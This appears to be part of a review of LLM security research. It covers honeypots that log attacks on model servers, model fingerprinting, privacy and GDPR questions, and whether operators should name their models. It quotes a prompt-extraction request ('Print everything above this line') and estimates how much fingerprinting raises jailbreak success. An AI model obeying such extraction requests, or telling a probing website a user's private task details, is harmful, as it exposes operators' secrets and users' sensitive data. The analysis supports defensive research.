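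The system prompt may also contain secrets. Comparing conversations can show that two services probably use the same hidden prompt, as an earlier section explained, but some visitors ask for the text directly. On their decoy servers, Elzer and colleagues recorded 138 requests for earlier messages, such as "Print everything above this line". Other visitors asked for passwords and the names of companies or projects. On a real server, a leaked system prompt or conversation could expose information about the operator's business or its users.

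### Whose data is in the honeypot?

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing their own systems. Pasquini and colleagues used simulated applications and ran their own copy of HuggingChat, so their experiments didn't expose any real operator's configuration or users' conversations. However, only tests on real services can show whether the methods work there. Researchers planning one should check the service's terms, which may forbid attempts to discover its underlying components.

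Honeypots collect outsiders' data by design. Their logs may contain a visitor's IP address, a prompt with someone's name in it, or a key that the visitor stole from a third party. The address may belong to someone whose computer an intruder has hijacked.

Elzer and colleagues obtained their university's permission to run decoys on its network. They disguised the visitors' addresses before publishing the data but released the full contents of the requests. Their ethics statement doesn't mention removing personal details from the requests. Some that they printed in the paper contain identifying information, including a Bitcoin address from a demand for money. Publishing the contents lets other researchers check the findings, but disguising an address does little to protect a sender whose name is in the prompt.

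The method of disguising addresses matters too. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria hashed their participants' internet addresses, replacing each with a code calculated from it. The most common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer that can calculate a billion codes a second could try them all in about four seconds and recover every address. Including a long secret key in the calculation prevents this, as long as nobody else obtains the key.

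Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that their decoys don't need visitors' consent. They cite guidelines for passive internet measurement, under which researchers only receive traffic and don't interfere with anyone else's systems. Their software can't attack a visitor or pass on an attack, and they made it a rule never to disclose visitors' real addresses. They also argue that the deception doesn't burden anyone who isn't already scanning automatically or trying to gain unauthorized access.

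This defense of watching scanners is reasonable, but it is weaker when applied to third parties whose details the scanners send. The owner of a stolen key never visited the decoy, yet the researchers may now hold a key that still works. They could reduce the risk by storing only a coded version of each key and warning the company that issued it.

The legal question is separate from the ethical one. Both teams work in the European Union, where an internet address or a prompt can count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. The regulation still applies to addresses replaced with pseudonyms as long as someone can reverse the replacement. It recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, sometimes without consent, but the processing must be necessary and proportionate.

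A website that asks agents about their tasks could collect more sensitive data than a decoy model server could. Drosera's notice, for example, asks each agent to describe what it is working on. An honest assistant might reply that it is comparing clinics for a user with a particular illness. The user never chose to tell the website this and may never find out that the assistant did. A site could test whether a visitor is a language model nearly as well by asking it to solve a harmless puzzle.

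### Should operators name their models?

Customers, researchers and investigators have good reasons to want operators to disclose which model they use. A researcher needs the exact version to make an experiment repeatable, and a patient may want to know which company receives their medical questions. The same information would let an attacker start practicing attacks on the right model immediately.

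How much this helps the attacker depends on how well secrecy works now. In the earlier example based on Muse-Spark-1.2, a tailored attack succeeded 61.9% of the time and an attack developed on other models 14.2%. If the attacker uses AdaptPrint, which picked the right model from 12 candidates 87% of the time, the expected success rate is

0.87 × 61.9% + 0.13 × 14.2% ≈ 56%

Publishing the name would raise this to about 62%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that secrecy offers little protection against an attacker willing to spend a few cents on fingerprinting. Secrecy helps more against careless attackers and for services that fingerprinting tools identify poorly. It also forces attackers to send probes, which a watchful operator might notice.

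If operators published the names of their models, customers who trust the operator and only want to know which model it uses wouldn't need to probe. Customers who suspect fraud still would, because a dishonest reseller already publishes a name, which may be false. Customers would also still need to test for unannounced changes. Published names would make both checks easier, because customers would have only one model to verify.

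An operator could also publish the developer's name and disclose the exact model version only to customers and auditors. This would satisfy many people who want to know where their data goes. But an attacker can become a customer, so the restriction would work best for services that check who their customers are. It would do little for a free public chatbot.

Disclosing which model an application uses would not stop eavesdropping and could make it slightly easier. McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate classifier for each model, and the attacker in *NetEcho* needs to know which application the victim is using. Operators who disclose their model therefore still need padding or batching to protect users' conversations.

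Agents raise the same conflict, but the user's privacy is at stake as well as the operator's. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria describe Web Bot Auth, a system in which an agent signs its requests so that a website can confirm which agent is visiting. An honest site would then not need to analyze every visitor's typing and mouse movements, but a malicious site could use the signatures to choose which visitors to attack. Users may therefore want their agents to identify themselves only to sites they trust.
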